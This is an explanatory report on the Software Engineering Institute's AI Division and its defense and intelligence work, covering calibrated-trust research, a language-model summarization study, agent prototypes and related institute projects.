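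The SEI advertised the job at two levels. The senior version requires eight years of relevant experience with a bachelor's degree or five with a master's. The junior version requires four years with a bachelor's or two with a master's. Both jobs require the engineer to work on site five days a week, in Pittsburgh or Arlington, and to be able to get and keep a security clearance. A recruitment site labels the junior job "Top Secret/SCI." SCI stands for sensitive compartmented information, intelligence that the government restricts to people it has approved for a particular program. The advertisement itself does not specify a clearance level, and applicants do not need to have a clearance already.

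The clearance rule excludes many of the foreign researchers at Carnegie Mellon from these jobs, because the US government normally grants clearances only to citizens. They could still work with the division on unclassified research, which may be how Gaston meant to involve the university's AI experts.

At least one other lab exists, the AI for Autonomy Lab, which studies how to develop and use autonomous systems where mistakes would have serious consequences. The Software Engineering Institute advertised a position there in *Senior Autonomous Systems Research Scientist*. In a more general notice, it sought a machine learning engineer to conduct and lead research that "matches critical U.S. government needs."

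Job advertisements do not show how large the division is, because one advertisement may cover several openings or only replace someone who has left. The two Mission Innovation Lab advertisements could be for one job that the SEI was willing to fill at either level.

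## The division's research and how its defense focus changed

By July 2023 the AI Division had four focus areas: AI engineering, AI for mission, digital transformation and emerging technology. Mark Sherman, a technical director at the Software Engineering Institute, presented them in an institute briefing that described each of the first three in one line and did not explain the fourth.

Suppose a Navy command wants software to spot small boats in drone video. Under AI for mission, the division would build the boat detector and get it working for the command. Under AI engineering, it would develop methods that other teams could reuse, such as how to test a detector in fog. In 2021, Gaston had listed some of the trade-offs involved, including accuracy, the amount of computing needed, the size and power limits of the device, and how easily people can interpret the output. Under digital transformation,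 the division would prepare the command itself, which needs people to label new video, retrain the model and decide when to stop using it.

A later job advertisement, Carnegie Mellon University's *Autonomy Engineer* (2026), describes the division's work in four points that closely match the 2023 areas. The last point, to investigate "emerging AI and AI-adjacent technologies", helps explain the fourth area. For the Navy command, that might mean a new type of sensor or chip.

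The division's projects are harder to identify because the SEI usually announces work in the name of the whole institute. Often the only clues are job titles and author lists.

### Measuring trust in AI systems

In 2023 the SEI and the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness* covered the plans. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, there were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI.

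Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its performance warrants. A sensor might identify vehicles well by day and badly at night. A gunner who always accepts its identifications would trust it too much at night, and one who always ignores them would trust it too little by day. Testing the sensor alone would reveal neither mistake, so researchers have to study the gunner too.

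The SEI leads CaTE, which works with all the military branches. One partner is an Army laboratory at the DEVCOM Armaments Center that studies soldiers' behavior. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, a presentation by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, describes how the laboratory gathered measures of trust from more than 80 soldiers in tabletop exercises, mock combat, simulations and engineering events. The researchers wrote a survey specifically for AI weapon systems. They also joined soldiers in a live exercise with real equipment and recorded problems in how people and machines worked together. They used what they learned to set up a virtual experiment with the same terrain, controllers and systems. Simulation lets researchers repeat a situation many times, which is rarely practical in the field. The presentation focuses on these methods, so it doesn't show whether the soldiers trusted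 the weapons too much or too little.

CaTE also produced a guidebook on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), an entry in an outside research log, dates it to April 11, 2025. The guidebook recommends ways to develop and test such weapons when they include machine learning, with an emphasis on whether the system is trustworthy and whether its operators trust it. These recommendations are useful, but weaker than the standards CaTE set out to develop.

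The AI Division probably ran much or all of the SEI's share of CaTE. The university credited "SEI researchers" without naming a division, but the subject is part of AI engineering. The guidebook's first listed author, Andrew Mellinger, led the Emerging Technology Center's network defense project in 2015 and helped write the institute's 2019 guide to AI engineering.

### Language models for intelligence agencies

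The division's role is clearer in the Mayflower Project. At the White House's request, the ODNI began to explore what the intelligence agencies could do with large language models, and it sponsored Mayflower at the SEI from May to September 2023. Shannon Gallagher, an AI engineering team lead, and Rachel Dzombak, by then special advisor to the division's director, discussed the findings and recommendations in a Software Engineering Institute podcast. The division therefore at least took part in the project and quite possibly ran it.

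Gallagher and Mellinger also worked on *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Report Summarization* (Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025), a study with published figures. The acknowledgments identify the sponsor only as "the Independent Agency", and the nine authors list the SEI as their affiliation without a division. The study examined how an agency could summarize sensitive reports using its own computers, with one or two graphics processors and often no human-written summaries for comparison.

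The researchers used public documents from the National Archives as stand-ins for secret ones. They further trained Llama 7B, a small language model from Meta, on 6,263 documents. The training took about five hours and used LoRA, a method that needs relatively little computing power and that the division's job advertisements also mention. The original and adapted models then each summarized 1,566 other documents three times.

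Many of the summaries were garbage. Some consisted of computer code or rows of dashes, and some were instructions to install Adobe Reader. The team wrote simple rules to catch these, such as flagging any summary that contained the word "summary" three or more times. When the researchers read 100 summaries themselves, their judgments matched the rules' results on 88.

To judge relevance without a reference summary, they used a program that estimates how much of a text belongs to each of eight topics. If **a** is the list of topic shares for an article and **s** the list for its summary, the topic similarity is

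TS = (**a** · **s**) / (|**a**| |**s**|).

A score of 1 means that both have the same mix of topics, and a score near 0 means that they have almost nothing in common. Averaged over the three runs, the results were:

| | Original model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid summaries | about 36% | about 15% |
| Topic similarity, all summaries | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Topic similarity, valid summaries only | 0.89 | 0.83 |

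Rallapalli and colleagues concluded that the extra training mainly reduced the number of invalid summaries and did not improve the valid ones. But the last row may slightly understate the adapted model's performance. That model produced valid summaries for many documents on which the original had failed, and those were probably harder to summarize, perhaps because of scanning errors. Comparing the models only on documents for which both produced valid summaries would settle this.

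The study also shows why the SEI emphasizes testing so heavily. A second automatic measure, meant to check a summary's facts against its source, gave the original model an average of about 0.49 with or without the garbage. An agency that relied on this measure alone could have missed that a third of its summaries were useless. The percentages are dated because Llama 7B is far weaker than the models of 2026.

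The SEI also worked with OpenAI on a paper about the opportunities and risks of using language models for cybersecurity, and featured it on its website in April 2024. The subject could have fallen under either the AI Division or the CERT Division.

### Agents and uncrewed vehicles

By 2026 SEI staff were also helping to build AI agents for military planning. *Agentic AI Analysis from a CMIST National Security Fellow* (Weingartner, 2026) describes Aegis-4, a prototype for teams that defend military networks. Air Force Major Gabrielle Nesburg, a fellow at Carnegie Mellon, developed it after finding that these teams often start with goals as vague as "find malicious activity" and then collect far too much data.

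Aegis-4 divides the planning among four agents, while people keep control of the resulting plan. The first agent describes the network and the mission that depends on it. The second writes questions whose answers would affect a commander's decision, such as whether an intruder has altered a fuel depot's delivery records. The third matches each question to known attacker behavior and to the data that would reveal it, and the fourth checks whether the sensors are in the right places to collect that data.

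Military operators and analysts tried Aegis-4 alongside their usual manual planning at a US Cyber Command AI Task Force event. Weingartner gives no scores or planning times from the trial. Anand Rao, a Carnegie Mellon professor, called the prototype viable, but Rao was Nesburg's mentor and so not an independent judge. The SEI supplied a project lead, an engineering lead and a software developer, Violet Turri, who had written with Dzombak about testing AI. An Air Force officer directed the shared work, and the AI Division probably took part, though this is not on record.

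The division's own work on autonomy is easier to identify, because the AI for Autonomy Lab belongs to it. In July 2026 the lab advertised for an engineer, mainly to improve its simulations by building detailed digital copies of vehicles and their surroundings. Developers can use these to train and test an uncrewed boat's collision avoidance without risking a boat. The job covers air, sea and land vehicles, along with problems such as tracking objects and getting several machines to cooperate. The advertisement is evidence of the lab's plans, not of any results.

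### AI work in the other two divisions

Some of the SEI's best-known AI projects, including the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), did not come from the AI Division. The institute announced AISIRT in November 2023. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, the team would analyze, respond to, and lead research on security threats involving AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024) reports that it started partial operations in August 2023 and full operations that October, focusing on systems used by defense and national security organizations.

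The SEI modeled the team on teams that handle ordinary computer security incidents. The team responds to incidents, develops tools for finding flaws, manages the flaws that are found and tracks new threats. After about six months, its representatives Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill told a security conference that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities" and that existing security processes were mature enough to adapt. This partly supports extending existing practice instead of founding a new discipline. But they also said the tools for finding AI flaws were not yet good enough, and McIlvenny expected at least 20 percent of the team's structure to change.

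By 2026 the team had a new source of reports in FLARE-AI, an open-source website where anyone can report a flaw in an AI system. SEI staff advised on the project. The site produces a standard, machine-readable report that the user can send to developers, government agencies or the SEI. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports to the SEI go to specialists from AISIRT and the CERT Coordination Center, who can alert every company whose product has the same flaw. Someone who reports a flaw to only one company might never learn which others have it.

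AISIRT is essentially a CERT project. Infosecurity Magazine traces its development to the university and the CERT Division's partner network, McIlvenny leads it as part of the SEI's threat analysis work, and it receives reports through CERT's system. The university promised to draw on AI experts from across Carnegie Mellon. The announcement does not mention the AI Division, though its staff may well have helped.

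The Software Solutions Division led work on the AI Adoption Maturity Model, a method for assessing how ready an organization is to use AI. The SEI published it with the consulting firm Accenture in June 2026. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU's Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework To Help Organizations* names Ipek Ozkaya as the project's leader and mentions no role for the AI Division. Her team and Accenture interviewed more than two dozen executives, surveyed nearly 600 practitioners and reviewed more than 100 earlier, similar efforts. They then tried the model at several Fortune 500 companies.

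The model covers eight areas, including strategy, workforce, data, engineering and risk, and places an organization at one of five levels from "exploratory" to "future-ready". The assessment is meant to expose gaps, such as a company having excellent engineers but no one responsible for risk. A Bosch subsidiary that took part in a pilot said the results helped it set priorities, but the university offers no data on whether organizations at higher levels get more out of AI. The AI Division's absence is notable because the subject is very close to digital transformation, one of the division's four areas.

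The Software Solutions Division also presented a free tool for testing AI, called AI Robustness, or AIR. In Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Tool Helps Federal Agencies Detect AI Bias and Build Trust*, division director Anita Carleton and project lead Linda Parker Gates describe the tool, which looks for cause and effect behind a classifier's answers. A classifier might, for instance, learn to recognize tanks by the mud around them because most tanks in its training photographs stood in mud. It would seem accurate until it had to classify a tank on a paved road. AIR is supposed to help users find out why such a classifier goes wrong. In September 2025, the SEI was still looking for DoD partners to try it.

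### The center and the division compared

The main differences between the Emerging Technology Center and its successor are these:

| | Emerging Technology Center | AI Division |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Many new technologies, from graph software to 3D printing | AI and "AI-adjacent" technologies |
| Organizing idea | Making "recently possible" technology practical for government | AI engineering |
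| Typical project | A standard for graph software | Language models for intelligence agencies |
| Formal standing | A center alongside two divisions | One of three divisions |

The center's research narrowed, but much of this happened before the division existed. By 2021 the center worked on advanced computing, applied AI and human-machine interaction, a much shorter list than in 2015. The institute added AI engineering in 2018, according to *Introduction to Carnegie Mellon University Software Engineering Institute (CMU SEI)* (Carleton, 2022). The new division gave this existing change a name and a higher rank. AI is also a broad subject, covering work as different as simulating boats and summarizing reports.

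Testing seems to have become a subject of research in its own right at the division, whereas the center had mostly treated it as a step in a project. CaTE and the 2021 research agenda fit the description of a move from prototypes to methods and testing, but that description is less accurate for the work as a whole. The center had already produced a software standard with its own tests and had planned benchmarks for machine learning. The division also still builds things. AI for mission is one of its four areas, and the autonomy engineer's duties include turning research into "prototype operational capabilities".

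The claim that the work became more military is the hardest to judge. The available evidence suggests that the customers are much the same. The center already served defense and intelligence customers, and in 2021 Carnegie Mellon University described its purpose as "leap-ahead mission capabilities" for the DoD and other agencies. INSA also uses "leap-ahead" to describe the AI that Gaston's division now helps the defense and national security community to field.

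The research may have moved closer to combat. None of the center's projects in the 2015 and 2018 reviews was about weapons, whereas CaTE has produced a guidebook on autonomous weapons. The center also ran a consortium that included American Express and the bank PNC, while the projects most clearly linked to the division have government sponsors. This evidence is slight and covers only unclassified projects that the SEI chose to publicize. Classified work at the center, the division or both could change the conclusion.

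The SEI's other divisions also worked on AI. In 2022 Carleton listed better software engineering and cybersecurity among the goals of the institute's AI strategy, so some overlap was intentional. The 2023 briefing listed a CERT program on the security and resilience of autonomous systems, which is close to the AI for Autonomy Lab's field. AI also became more prominent in the Software Solutions Division after 2021. In December 2022, according to Robert, Ozkaya ran a directorate there called Engineering Intelligent Software Systems. By June 2026 she was running one called AI-Native Software Engineering.
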